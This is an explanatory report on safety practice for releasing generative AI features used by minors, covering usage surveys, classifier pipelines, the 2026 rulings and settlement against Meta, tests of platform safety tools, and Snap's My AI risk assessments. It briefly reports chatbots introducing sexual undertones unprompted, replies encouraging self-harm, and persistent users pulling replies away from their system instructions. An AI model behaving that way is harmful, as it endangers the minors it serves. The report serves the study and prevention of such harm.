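# Safety practices for releasing generative AI features on large platforms used by adults and minors

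## Generative AI on large platforms and the minors who use it

A generative AI feature is a part of a product that produces new text, images, audio or video in response to a user. Since late 2022, companies with hundreds of millions of users have added these features to search engines, messaging apps and social networks, and have launched new products built almost entirely around them. Adults and minors mostly use the same features. Minors are users under 18, and teens are minors aged 13 to 17. Safety practice for these releases is a company's work to find out how a feature could hurt someone, make that harm less likely, and notice and respond when it happens.

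The work follows a rough order. Before launch, a company writes a risk assessment, which describes who could be harmed, how, how often, and what will reduce the harm. It decides what the feature may do for minors, which requires some form of age assurance, meaning any method of finding out or estimating a user's age, from a stated birthday to an identity check. In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system break its rules. The results go to a launch review, where the company internally decides to approve, change, delay or refuse the release. The company can then choose a staged release, opening the feature to a small share of users and widening access if set conditions hold. Incidents, which are events in which the feature caused harm or came close to it, come later, and sometimes there is a rollback, which means returning to an earlier version or switching the feature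 off.

### The kinds of feature

The best-known kind is the general assistant, a chatbot that will take on almost any request. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Four years later its consumer product lead, Adam Fry, said it had 1.2 billion weekly users, according to ClawBeat's summary of an interview with him, *OpenAI* (2026). ChatGPT reached a billion users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. A company that plans to fix problems as its audience grows therefore has less time than the social networks had.

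Other assistants are built into apps that people already use for something else. Snapchat added My AI in February 2023, and Meta announced Meta AI, now in WhatsApp, that September. Meta's apps average 3.64 billion daily users (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*), though only some of them talk to the assistant. Users don't have to look for these assistants or sign up for them separately, so a 13-year-old who joined to message friends gets one too.

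An AI character, also called a companion, is a chatbot with a persona, often designed for ongoing personal conversation. Character.AI, which opened to the public in September 2022, offers a large library of them. It ranked fifth among the chatbots US teens use, behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Meta AI and Copilot, according to Pew Research Center figures reported in iHeart's *Nearly 3 In 10 Teens Say They Use AI Chatbots Every Day* (2025). CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions* cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72% of teens had tried a companion and 52% were regular users. Only 64% of teens in Pew's survey used any chatbot at all, so the two surveys almost certainly counted different things.

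Image and video generators turn a written request, or a photograph plus a request, into a picture or clip. OpenAI added an image generator to ChatGPT in October 2023, and ChatGPT users now make 1.5 billion images a week, according to Fry. Types of generative AI features overlap. A single product can answer homework questions, draw, speak aloud and play a character if the user asks it to, so a feature's label is a poor guide to its risks.

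### How many minors use chatbots, and for what

None of these company totals separates minors from adults, so the evidence on minors comes from surveys. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, Pew, 2026) reports a survey of 1,458 US teens and their parents, conducted between September 25 and October 9, 2025. Of the teens, 64% used chatbots, but only about half of the parents thought their teen did. Teens had used chatbots to search for information (57%), get help with schoolwork (54%) and have fun (47%). Fewer had used them for casual conversation (16%) or for emotional support or advice (12%).

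Newer surveys include younger children. For Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), the research firm SSRS surveyed 1,204 Americans aged 9 to 17 in March 2026 and found that 67% had used an AI chatbot, including 58% of those aged 9 to 12. A second Common Sense Media survey, of 1,211 people in the same age range, was published in October in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026). It reported use by 77% of teens and just under half of those aged 9 to 12. The figure for the younger group may be lower than in the March survey because the question seems to have covered only free time, not school. Even so, 36% of nine-year-olds had used these products, most of which set a minimum age of 13. In Europe, the research network EU Kids Online (2026) surveyed 25,592 children aged 9 to 16 in 17 countries during 2025. It found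 that 72% had used generative AI in the past month, though the share varied widely by country, from 40% in Ireland to 94% in Austria.

Products built for children have not drawn them away from general-purpose ones. Hallitschke, Dissanayake and Nguyen (2026), in *Open Problem*, point out that even among children who have access to a child-centered AI platform, more than half mostly use something else, and only 4% name a school or educational tool as their main one. The researchers suspect this is partly habit, since the general-purpose products came first. If so, a company cannot count on a separate children's version to move minors off its main product.

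The number of minors who talk to chatbots about their feelings is less certain. Pew's figure is 12%, while a study by Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues found 19.2% among Americans aged 12 to 21 in 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier, according to *More youths report using AI chatbots* (2026). Common Sense Media found 37% among children who use AI, or about 32% of all children. The Jed Foundation, a suicide-prevention charity, reported a share of more than half among middle and high school students in *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026). Sandle (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* that the share using chatbots for mental health support in England was nearly 3%.

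Much of this spread probably comes from how the questions were worded. "Discussing feelings or personal problems" includes complaining about a friend, which few teens would call mental health support. The samples also matter. According to *JED Releases Preliminary Research on How Teens Are Using Artificial Intelligence*, the Jed Foundation's students came from 21 schools and districts already enrolled in its programs, which may not resemble other schools. Pew's number is the safer estimate for American teens in late 2025, but it is probably too low by now, given the growth McBain's team measured.

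The choice of figure matters a good deal on a large platform. Suppose a feature has 200 million accounts, 20 million of which belong to minors. If 3% of those minors use it for support, that is 600,000 people. At 12% it is 2.4 million, and at 32% it is 6.4 million.

Some minors who use these features will already be in serious trouble. The Jed Foundation found that students who used AI when in distress were more likely to report poor mental health and past suicidal thoughts or attempts. Its head of research, Kayla Anderson, told NPR that the data cannot show whether chatbots contribute to the distress or distress leads students to chatbots (*Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots*, 2026). A company planning a launch has to prepare for these users either way.

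### From a message to a reply

When a user presses "send", several programs run in sequence, and the language model is only one of them. Details differ between companies, but a typical chain looks like this:

1. The app assembles the input. The user's message goes last. Before it come the system instructions, a text that the company writes and the user normally does not see, which sets the assistant's role, tone and limits. (An AI character's persona is largely text of this sort.) The app also adds the conversation so far and any stored notes about the user. A company can write stricter instructions for accounts that it believes belong to minors.
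2. An input classifier scores the message. A classifier is a model that labels a message or conversation, for example as showing a risk of self-harm. If the score passes a threshold, the app can refuse the request, hand the conversation to a more cautious model or show a crisis line.
3. The model produces the reply in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every position it computes a probability for each possible next token, given all the text before it. The software then draws one token, usually with some randomness, and repeats the process. Training sets these probabilities, so the choice of training data and later training on preferred answers are safeguards as well.
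4. An output classifier scores the reply, either before the user sees it or while it is appearing on the screen. The app can block it, cut it off or replace it. For an image generator, this step checks the finished picture.
5. The app saves the conversation and, where the product has a memory, a few notes from it (a name, an exam, a breakup). Those notes return in step 1 the next time. A company can limit what the memory keeps about a minor. It can also run classifiers over whole saved conversations, to catch a pattern that no single message reveals.

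System instructions and separate classifiers fail in different ways. System instructions are quick and easy to change, but they are just more text in the model's input, and a long conversation or a persistent user can cause the replies to deviate from them. A separate classifier isn't vulnerable to persuasion in the same way, but it makes its own mistakes, and lowering its threshold to catch more harmful messages also blocks more harmless ones.

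For minors there is the further problem that most classifiers learned to spot other things. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *YouthSafe*, collected 344 real conversations from 15 young people aged 13 to 21, split them into single exchanges, labeled the risky ones and added synthetic dialogues to cover rarer risks. They then ran widely used classifiers on the data. The measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged exchanges that really are risky) and recall (the share of risky exchanges that get flagged):

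F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1, OpenAI's moderation tool scored 0.09 and Aegis, the best of the existing systems, scored 0.73. The scores were low partly because the test counted risks, such as emotional overreliance, that general tools do not try to detect. A platform that relies on such a tool alone to protect minors is not screening for those risks. A model that the team trained on its own data scored 0.88, with a recall of 0.89, so it still missed about one risky exchange in nine. It was tested on data much like its training data, so other platforms should expect worse results.

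### What differs from a social media feed

A feed mostly shows posts that other people made, which the platform's software selects and orders. That selection, along with features that keep young users scrolling, was at issue in the litigation that led to Meta's $18 billion settlement with US states in August 2026. With a chatbot, the company's own system writes the replies, so there is no outside author whose account the company could suspend, and the company has to change its own product to fix a bad reply.

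Feeds are also personalized, but thousands of people may see the same harmful video, any of them can report it, and the platform can remove it for everyone at once. A chatbot's reply usually has one reader. If that reader is a child who tells no one, the company may never get a complaint, and this seems to be common. In Common Sense Media's March survey, 17% of the children who used chatbots said one had shown or told them something that was not OK or not meant for their age. Of those children, 33% told a trusted adult and 53% did not. Similarly, in McBain's study, 63% of the young people who took mental health questions to a chatbot had not discussed it with anyone. User reports, which social networks rely on heavily, will therefore miss much of what goes wrong in private chats.

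The same request can also get different answers because of the random draw in step 3, the earlier conversation, the stored notes and companies' updates to their models. A single good answer in a test is therefore weak evidence of safety. A better measure is the failure rate, which is the share of test conversations of a stated kind in which the system broke its rules. Suppose the invented feature fails in one conversation out of 100,000, and each of its 20 million minors has one conversation a day. It would fail 200 times a day, yet a tester who tried fifty conversations would almost certainly see no failures.

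Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says in *A reckoning on social media addiction came late for many kids* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) that social media remedies such as a two-hour cap or a night-time block are harder to justify for AI, because the same chatbot also tutors and helps with homework. Limiting certain kinds of conversation avoids that problem. OpenAI's teen accounts, introduced in August 2026, do this by banning romantic chats.

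### The main kinds of harm to minors

Sexual content includes explicit text and sexual role-play. In the real chat logs, Yu and colleagues found enough cases of chatbots introducing sexual undertones unprompted that they added a category for them. Self-harm is the gravest risk in conversation, where a reply may encourage it, explain a method or miss the signs. Yu and colleagues cite a 14-year-old who died by suicide after prolonged conversations with an AI character. Dependence means relying on the chatbot instead of other people or one's own effort. Among children who use AI daily, 42% told Common Sense Media that a month without it would be hard. Dangerous advice, such as on medicines or extreme diets, can sound as confident as good advice, and only 35% of the children in that survey knew that AI cannot tell true statements from false ones. Abuse imagery is sexual imagery of minors, which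 a generator without adequate safeguards can make from an ordinary photograph of a classmate. Loss of privacy depends on how much minors confide and how long a company may keep it. In the full results of the European survey (EU Kids Online, 2026), which cover 28,465 children in 19 countries, only 30% trusted companies to protect their privacy.

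## What courts and tests found about social media and minors

Social networks have been open to minors for about twenty years, so courts and researchers know far more about how those releases went than about chatbot releases. Much of the best evidence dates from 2026, when two American juries and a judge ruled against Meta, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and the company then settled with nearly every state. A verdict carries more weight than a settlement because jurors have heard evidence from both sides. A settlement commits the company to payments and changes without any ruling on whether the accusations were true.

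### The verdicts of March 2026

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in 2023 under the state's Unfair Practices Act, a consumer protection law, which made Meta's public statements a major issue in the case. On March 24, 2026, after a nearly seven-week trial in Santa Fe, jurors found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had engaged in "unconscionable" trade practices, meaning that they took unfair advantage of children's vulnerability and inexperience. They also found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had hidden its knowledge that adults were sexually exploiting children on its apps, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026).

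The jurors saw many of Meta's internal messages and reports on child safety, and heard from executives, engineers, whistleblowers who had left the company, psychiatric experts and local teachers. They considered whether specific safety statements by chief executive Mark Zuckerberg, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and global head of safety Antigone Davis had misled users. They also considered Meta's failure to enforce its own ban on users under 13. State agents had opened accounts posing as children, and one profile, of a 13-year-old girl, received many images and solicitations from child abusers, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity's *Evidence from CCS Research Center Impacts Landmark Ruling* (2026). Meta's lawyers argued that the company discloses the risks and works to remove harmful material, but admitted that some of it gets through.

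The jurors based the $375 million penalty on the number of violations rather than an estimate of damage. The law allows up to $5,000 per violation. One juror, Linda Payton, said the jury compromised on the number of teenagers affected and then chose the maximum for each. *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports 75,000 violations, which at $5,000 each comes to $375 million. The state had asked for more than five times that amount.

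A day later, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for deliberately designing addictive products that hooked one young user and led to harm, and it awarded $6 million, according to the NYU Center for Cybersecurity. Mosseri had testified there in February. The award is small, but the case came closer to the question a product team faces, which is whether its design choices injured someone who used the product as intended. One plaintiff's case cannot show how common such injuries are. The thousands of similar suits that individuals and school districts are still pursuing, according to the privacy group EPIC, may give a better idea.

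New Mexico's lawyers also had to address Section 230, a 30-year-old federal provision that protects platforms from liability for what their users post. They argued that Meta was still responsible for pushing harmful posts to children through its own algorithms. Section 230 would probably offer less protection to a company whose own model writes a harmful reply, since no user posted it, though courts will have to settle that.

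### The New Mexico order

The verdict did not require Meta to change its products. Judge Bryan Biedscheid was to decide on any changes in a second phase of the case, held without a jury. On August 6, 2026, he ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance. He compared its platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to the pollution factories produce. He ordered the company to pay another $567 million, which brought its total in the state to about $942 million.

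*A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) describes the rules the order also sets for the products. Users under 18 may spend at most 90 hours a month on the platforms, an average of three hours a day. Meta must display warnings, and it must hide like counts on minors' accounts unless a parent decides otherwise. It may not recommend a child's account to adults who have no connection to the child, and those adults may not message the child. The order also restricts AI chatbots. Torrez told Gioino that this part includes a direct ban on romantic and sexualized chatbot conversations with minors. That ban is the court action in these cases that bears most directly on generative AI.

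Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or algorithmic recommendations, although lawyers have made them the main targets in arguing that social media is addictive. The judge reasoned that other platforms use the same features, so restricting only Meta's would put the company at a competitive disadvantage. The decision is therefore not a finding that these features are harmless. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, told Huamani and Schuettler that the features have played a very important role in problematic use.

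Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics was less sure which features do the most damage. She expects the evidence against each feature to look weaker on its own, because the features affect children in combination. If she is right, a company could test a chatbot's memory, persona and reminder notifications separately, find little wrong with any of them, and still launch a harmful product.

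It is too early to know whether the order works. It covers only New Mexico and sets no deadline, and Meta has said it will appeal. The order also depends on knowing which users are children. Meta must ask for proof of age from users it knows or estimates to be under 13, but federal children's privacy law limits what data a court can make the company collect from them, even to check their age.

### The settlement with nearly every state

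On August 18, 2026, a federal trial opened in Oakland, California, on claims against Meta by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey. The four states wanted roughly $200 billion and changes to Meta's platforms. They belonged to a larger coalition, which alleged that Meta had deceived the public about the risks, used features that induce compulsive use, and collected data from children under 13 without parental consent. The claims relied heavily on Meta's own research and communications, according to EPIC. Meta settled in the trial's second week, so no jury decided whether the allegations were true.

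JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that Meta's main agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories and provides for up to $17.1 billion, while Texas reached a separate deal for more than $1 billion. Together these make up the widely reported $18 billion, but Meta may pay much less. Calvert's *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General* (2026) says that about $5.3 billion depends on Google and TikTok adopting similar time limits, night blocks and age checks, and each paying a similar sum into the same fund. If they refuse, Meta pays less than $13 billion under the main agreement, spread over ten years.

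Meta's obligations expire after those ten years. For users aged 13 to 17, they include:

- a limit of two hours a day across Facebook and Instagram combined
- a default block on both apps between midnight and 6 a.m.
- no push notifications from 8 a.m. to 3 p.m. on school days, unless a supervising parent changes this
- hidden like counts, again unless a parent decides otherwise
- no filters that reshape a face in ways that only cosmetic surgery or extreme makeup could
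- the option of a chronological feed that is not personalized

Meta must also get better at keeping out children under 13 and at spotting teens who claim to be adults. An independent auditor will check compliance for five years.

The settlement's limit of two hours a day comes to 60 hours in a 30-day month, which is stricter than the New Mexico order's monthly cap. A monthly cap also allows some very long days. The settlement is weaker on AI, because its product changes deal with feeds, notifications, filters, time and age. The filter rule comes closest to generative AI, since an image model could make such a filter, but it doesn't cover conversation. A company that copied the settlement's terms for a chatbot would have no rule about what the chatbot may say to a child. Torrez told Gioino that New Mexico had hoped a national deal would include its ban on romantic chatbots and its stronger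 protection against adults who target children in private messages. He was already drafting a state law to extend child safety protections to AI chatbots.

The child advocacy group Fairplay, in its statement to Gioino, praised the deal's night block but said the deal should restrict harmful features rather than give parents tools, and that it leaves recommendation algorithms on by default. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology objected to the age checks that all users will have to go through. Both objections also apply to chatbots, but they are hard to satisfy together, because a company that restricts features by default for minors needs to know which users are minors.

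### Tests of safety tools after release

The trials were largely about what Meta knew and said. Outside researchers have separately tested whether its safety tools work.

Arturo Béjar, a former Meta executive, ran a first round of tests on Instagram in March 2025. That June and July, he and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy reviewed all 53 items on Meta's public list of teen safety tools and tested 47, leaving out four that had little to do with safety and two for methodological reasons. The results appeared in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

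The researchers took their method from computer security. For each tool, they wrote a scenario that should trigger it and acted it out with test accounts, playing teens trying to get around their own restrictions, supervising parents, and people trying to reach teens with bad intentions. They left the teen accounts on default settings and tested them right after creating them and again two weeks later.

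The testers rated 30 tools (64%) red, meaning ineffective or no longer available. Another 9 (19%) reduced harm but had notable limitations, and 8 (17%) worked as advertised. The 64% combines tools that didn't work with tools that had been discontinued, because Meta's list consists of tools it had announced, and some, such as a reminder called "Take a Break", no longer existed. Both are a problem for parents who rely on the list, but they need different fixes. Among the tools that worked, Horwitz mentions one that silences notifications at night and another that requires parents to approve changes to a child's settings.

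Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative" in a statement quoted by The Independent. The company said the researchers had misstated how its tools work and how millions of parents and teens use them.

The same research group, now called the Cybersafety Research Center and run jointly by New York University and Northeastern University, then widened the work to Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. It tested 86 tools between December 2025 and June 2026, according to i24NEWS's *Can you actually keep your kids safe online* (2026). A tool passed only if it worked as described and a child could realistically use it. The researchers set up accounts for minors and for adults aged 25 or older, then checked whether a young person would come across the tool in normal use, whether a determined teen could get around it, and whether an adult could evade the limits on messaging minors.

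Only 35 of the 86 tools passed. Of the 51 that failed, 34 were broken, 9 never appeared and 8 were too hard to find, according to Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds*. The failure rate was therefore 59%, or 50% (43 of 86) if the tools that worked but were too hard to find are counted as passing. The table combines Northeastern's counts of tools with the failure rates Duffy reports in *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*.

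| Platform | Tools tested | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Snapchat | 11 | 73% |
| Instagram | 29 | 66% |
| YouTube | 22 | 55% |
| TikTok | 24 | 50% |

Many of the faults were simple. Search filters relied on lists of blocked words, and a misspelling often got past them. Instagram's search bar even suggested the misspellings. After a teen account on TikTok searched for material on eating disorders and self-harm, the app suggested further searches such as "how to pretend to eat your food". Every tool meant to stop users from mistreating one another failed, and only one in three tools against compulsive use passed.

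The companies disputed most of this. Meta said that some "missing" tools may have had nothing to trigger them. This is a fair point about warning screens for sensitive posts, which appear only if the feed contains such posts. Meta also said that Instagram's prompt to reconsider a cruel comment does not appear when two users follow each other. That may explain the test result, but children who follow each other can still bully each other. YouTube pointed out that parents can set time limits that a child cannot dismiss, and the study did not cover parental controls.

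Snap said the researchers had deliberately bypassed its protections and did not behave like typical users. That defense is harder to accept given that the researchers had used an adult account to search for a teen's username and send a friend request, which takes no special skill. New York Times reporters did the same nearly a month after the researchers had told Snap about it, according to The Star's *Many child safety features on social apps don't work, report finds* (2026).

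None of these researchers is neutral. Béjar and Damon McCoy, a co-founder of the center, were key witnesses against Meta in New Mexico, and the Heat Initiative, an advocacy organization, supported the 2026 study. The two studies also share authors and methods, so the second does not independently confirm the first. The newspaper's checks are more independent because its reporters replicated many of the findings themselves.

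A larger limitation is that test accounts show how a tool behaves in a given situation but don't measure how often real teens come to harm. Meta told Duffy that teens with its Teen Accounts see less sensitive content, have less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. That could be true even if most of the tools are faulty. Meta has the data to show it, but Fairplay complains in its report that the company counts the tools it has launched and does not publish how well they protect anyone.

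### How the releases went wrong

The cases and tests point to several failures in how companies release products to minors, though the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

One pattern in these findings is that companies had warnings and did not act on them. The New Mexico jury found that Meta concealed what it knew. In their foreword to Fairplay's report, Ian Russell and Maurine Molak, two bereaved parents, allege that senior leaders rebuffed employees who raised concerns. TikTok's response to an outside warning fits this pattern. After the 2026 study, it removed the harmful search suggestions, but a few searches about dieting still filled a teen account's suggestions with images that glorified not eating. Anneke Buffone, a psychologist who worked at Meta until January 2026, told The New York Times that safety teams had too few staff to fix such problems fully. If so, finding a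 fault before launch will not help much unless someone has time to fix it.

Protections were also too often optional. When a teen account on YouTube reached its 60-minute limit for short videos, the screen showed a link to change the limit and a button to ignore it for the day. Steve Wood, a former deputy head of Britain's data protection regulator, found that some major platforms had moved from default protections to tools that users must operate themselves. In LSE's *More work needed for regulation to drive systemic change*, he says this shifts responsibility for safety to the child.

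A weak protection that is on by default can do more for minors than a perfect one they have to switch on. Suppose, with made-up percentages, that 10% of the 20 million minors using the invented feature switch on a protection that works perfectly. It covers 2 million. If a protection that works only half the time is on by default and 10% switch it off, it gives the equivalent of full protection to 9 million. The optional tool would need to reach 45% of minors to do as well. Laura Edelson, who led the 2026 study, similarly concluded from the tools that passed that safe defaults worked very well, as did removing a risky function altogether for the youngest users.

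Companies also announced tools that a simple test would have shown to be faulty. Outsiders cannot see what testing the companies did, but it is easy to have one teen account insult another and see whether a prompt appears. The announcements were also hard to check. Lexie Matsumoto, who co-wrote the 2026 study, said that companies use phrases like "We make it difficult" without describing the measures behind them. *Analyzing Social Media Claims regarding Youth Online Safety Features* (Ma, Geissler and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers had documented the online risks to children well but had not comprehensively examined how platforms describe their efforts to reduce them. Promises would be more useful to parents and to the company's own engineers if a tester could turn them into pass-or-fail scenarios.

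Finally, age checks were weak, which undermines every other teen protection because a teen who has signed up as an adult gets none of them. The New Mexico jurors considered Meta's failure to keep out children under 13, the other states alleged that it had collected such children's data, and both the order and the settlement require better checks. TikTok's sign-up page did work, except when a child lied about their age on the first try. A child who enters an age under 13 goes straight to a version without search or messaging and cannot try again on that device with an older birthday.

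### How far the comparison with AI holds

These failures mostly come from how companies release and maintain products, so they could occur just as easily with a chatbot. The remedies transfer less easily. Sarah Kreps objects to time limits because a cap on a chatbot also cuts off tutoring and homework help. Her objection seems right for general assistants but weaker for AI characters, whose main use is companionship, and a company could reasonably cap characters but not assistants. Several other terms in the Meta settlement have no obvious use in a private chatbot conversation, which has no like counts or adult strangers.

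Some critics worry most about different harms from AI than from social media. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt told Huamani and Ortutay that AI is a much bigger threat to children than social media. His main concerns are young people's attachments to chatbots and "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting chatbots think for them. A time limit might reduce both a little, but limits on what the chatbot says address attachment more directly. New Mexico's order and OpenAI's rules for teen accounts both ban romantic chatbot conversations with minors, though neither addresses offloading. OpenAI's rules also stop ChatGPT from suggesting that it has personal feelings for the user.

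Huamani and Ortutay write that AI companies have added safeguards somewhat more quickly than social media companies did, perhaps because they have watched the scrutiny of social media grow. The dates support this. Meta bought Instagram in 2012 and introduced Teen Accounts in September 2024, about twelve years later. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and introduced its teen accounts in August 2026, three years and nine months later. The comparison is a little unfair to Instagram, which had some protections before 2024. In a 2021 press release, for example, nine years after the purchase, Meta said it was restricting adults from starting private conversations with teens who did not follow them.

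The advantage is smaller when measured in users. ChatGPT grew much faster than Facebook had, so it was already at or near a billion weekly users when its teen accounts arrived. The same delay now exposes many more children than it used to, so a company that wants to do better than the social networks did should compare how many minors used a feature before its protections arrived, as well as how many months passed. Using announcement dates can also understate the delay, since half of the social media tools in the 2026 study had been announced but did not work.

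Competition is likely to be as much of a problem for AI as it was for social media. Biedscheid would not restrict features that Meta's rivals could keep, and Meta made part of its payment depend on what Google and TikTok do, arguing that teens move easily between apps. Teens can also move between chatbots. A company that stops its AI character from flirting with a 14-year-old makes its product safer, but the 14-year-old may switch to another company's chatbot.

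## Writing the risk assessment before launch

Most of the failures on social media became known after release, when researchers tested the tools or lawyers obtained internal messages. A risk assessment lets a company do some of that work before launch. It is useful only if it can change the launch, for instance by leading someone to delay the feature, drop a function or add a safeguard.

### When the law requires one

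Laws in the EU and the UK require some companies to assess a feature before release, but each law misses some AI services.

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Risk assessment* (2025), requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year and before they deploy functions "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The risks include harm to minors, children's rights, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must consider how severe and probable each risk is, and how its algorithms, moderation, advertising and data practices affect it. It must keep the supporting documents for at least three years and give them to the European Commission on request. The article does not define "critical impact", so the company makes the first judgment about whether a new chatbot is likely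 to have one, a point at issue in the Commission's case over Grok, the chatbot on X.

Article 34's main gap is that it covers only very large services, meaning those with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). An AI character app with 10 million European users, most of them teenagers, would have no duty under the article.

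ChatGPT came under the article only on August 31, 2026, when the Commission designated it a very large search engine and gave it four months to comply. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT is a "hybrid service" because it can search the web, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties will apply to ChatGPT's search function, and that many questions will have to wait until the Commission begins supervising it. One of them is presumably whether the assessment has to cover conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web, such as one with a teenager about loneliness.

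Britain's *Online Safety Act 2023* has a lower threshold. Under section 11, a service that lets users share content with one another, and that children are likely to use, must assess the risks to children before making "any significant change" to its design or operation. It must count its child users in different age groups, consider each kind of harmful content separately, and examine how particular functions and its own business model raise or lower the risk. *Protection of children duties under the Online Safety Act*, from the regulator Ofcom, gives new services three months after launch to complete a first assessment. An established social network must therefore assess a chatbot before adding it, but a start-up whose users share chatbots with one another can launch before completing its assessment.

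Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the Act does not cover a chatbot that interacts only with the individual user, does not search multiple websites or databases, and cannot produce pornography. An AI character app built purely for private conversation could therefore be exempt. Ofcom investigated X over sexualized images made with Grok, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service in the same way, according to DCMS's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026).

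In April 2026 Parliament gave ministers the power to close this gap, and a consultation on how to use it runs until January 26, 2027. The proposals cover illegal content, such as abuse imagery and encouragement of suicide, but probably not harms that break no law, such as a 13-year-old's growing dependence on an AI character.

Data protection rules on risk assessment cover more chatbots, because they set no minimum number of users and apply to standalone chatbots as well as those inside social networks. Article 35 of the UK GDPR, Britain's version of the EU's data protection regulation, requires a data protection impact assessment before any use of personal data that is likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The company must describe what it will do with the data, show that this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks and set out its safeguards. Under Article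 36, if a high risk would remain, the company must consult the regulator before it starts.

The regulator interprets "rights and freedoms" broadly, so a company has to consider any harm its use of the data may cause. Some harms are still hard to describe as data protection failures, such as when a chatbot handles a girl's data properly but gives her dangerous dieting advice.

### Snap's five assessments of My AI

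An inquiry by Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) produced an unusually detailed public record of how a company assessed a chatbot used by minors. According to the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024), Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. Its first data protection assessment of My AI was dated February 24, three days before it launched the chatbot to paying subscribers. Snap had asked the ICO for a meeting in March, but the meeting took place on April 20, the day after Snap opened My AI to all its UK users. When the ICO then asked to see the assessment, Snap declined, calling it a "live document", and handed over its versions only after a formal notice.

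In October 2023 the Commissioner provisionally found the first four versions inadequate. He proposed to order Snap to stop processing UK users' data for My AI until it produced a proper assessment. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). In the Commissioner's provisional view, Snap had failed to:

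- describe what it did with the data, including how long it kept each type and how it used conversations for advertising
- consider how a chatbot differs from a search box, for example in what users might confide to it
- assess the risks of advertising to teens, of handling sensitive data on a large scale, and of teens not understanding how My AI used their data
- explain how its safeguards worked, or include any specifically for teens in the first two versions, although it had written that their age "compounded" the other risks

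Snap's listed safeguards also included a notice telling new users not to share sensitive information. Snap later removed that instruction from the notice without recording why.

The oddest problem was that all four versions of Snap's risk assessment rated the risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" even after safeguards, and marked it as "accepted". On its face, that rating obliged Snap to consult the regulator before launch. Snap said its staff had judged the risk to be medium but recorded it wrongly, and a senior executive confirmed this in a signed witness statement. The Commissioner accepted the explanation, but remarked that Snap had made an important error four times without noticing. If Snap's explanation is right, it seems unlikely that anyone relied on the risk table to decide whether to launch, because they should have stopped when they saw the "high" rating.

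Snap submitted a fifth version of its risk assessment on November 22, 2023. In it, Snap described step by step how data moved through its own systems, OpenAI (whose model My AI used) and Microsoft (which supplied advertisements), and gave user numbers and retention periods. For each of seven risks, Snap now explained its ratings, its safeguards and how far they reduced the risk. One of these risks was that teens might rely too much on My AI for emotional support and become isolated or lonely. Snap assessed the risks to teens separately, against each of the 15 principles in the ICO's children's code. It also described, for the first time, alternatives that it had rejected.

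Snap's safeguards for teens included age-appropriate instructions to the model, based on the lower of a user's stated and estimated age. Snap also showed teens a notice advising them to speak to an adult if they were unsure about an answer. Parents could see whether their teen was using My AI, and Snap later let them switch it off.

On May 21, 2024, the Commissioner decided that the fifth version of Snap's assessment complied with Article 35 and that Snap had not broken Article 36, so he issued no enforcement notice. The ICO's *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024) told the industry to deal with data protection risks before bringing products to market. The outcome weakened that message, because Snap did not produce a compliant assessment until almost nine months after its first launch and did not have to withdraw the chatbot in the meantime.

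The Commissioner checked whether Snap had done the analysis, but did not decide whether its conclusions were right. For example, Snap had predicted that people would be "more tentative" with My AI than with older query-based services. He expressly made no finding on that prediction, which looks doubtful now that so many teens take their problems to chatbots. He cited a High Court ruling that a company must use reasonable judgment after reasonable enquiry, and that it fails if its approach is "demonstrably false" or "clearly lacking", so a company can meet the standard and still be badly wrong about the risk.

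Anyone reading another company's assessment can look for the same faults: single-word ratings with no reasons, safeguards that no longer match the product, and a risk rating that had no effect on the decision. Weak assessments can persist even when companies report regularly. Liberties and EPD's *From First to Second Iteration* compares the first two rounds of reports under the Digital Services Act and finds no substantive change in how companies treat risks to elections and public debate. The companies still mostly attributed those risks to "bad actors". The study did not look at minors, but attributing risk mainly to bad actors would be a serious mistake with a chatbot, which can harm a child who uses it as intended.

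### Describing the feature and its users

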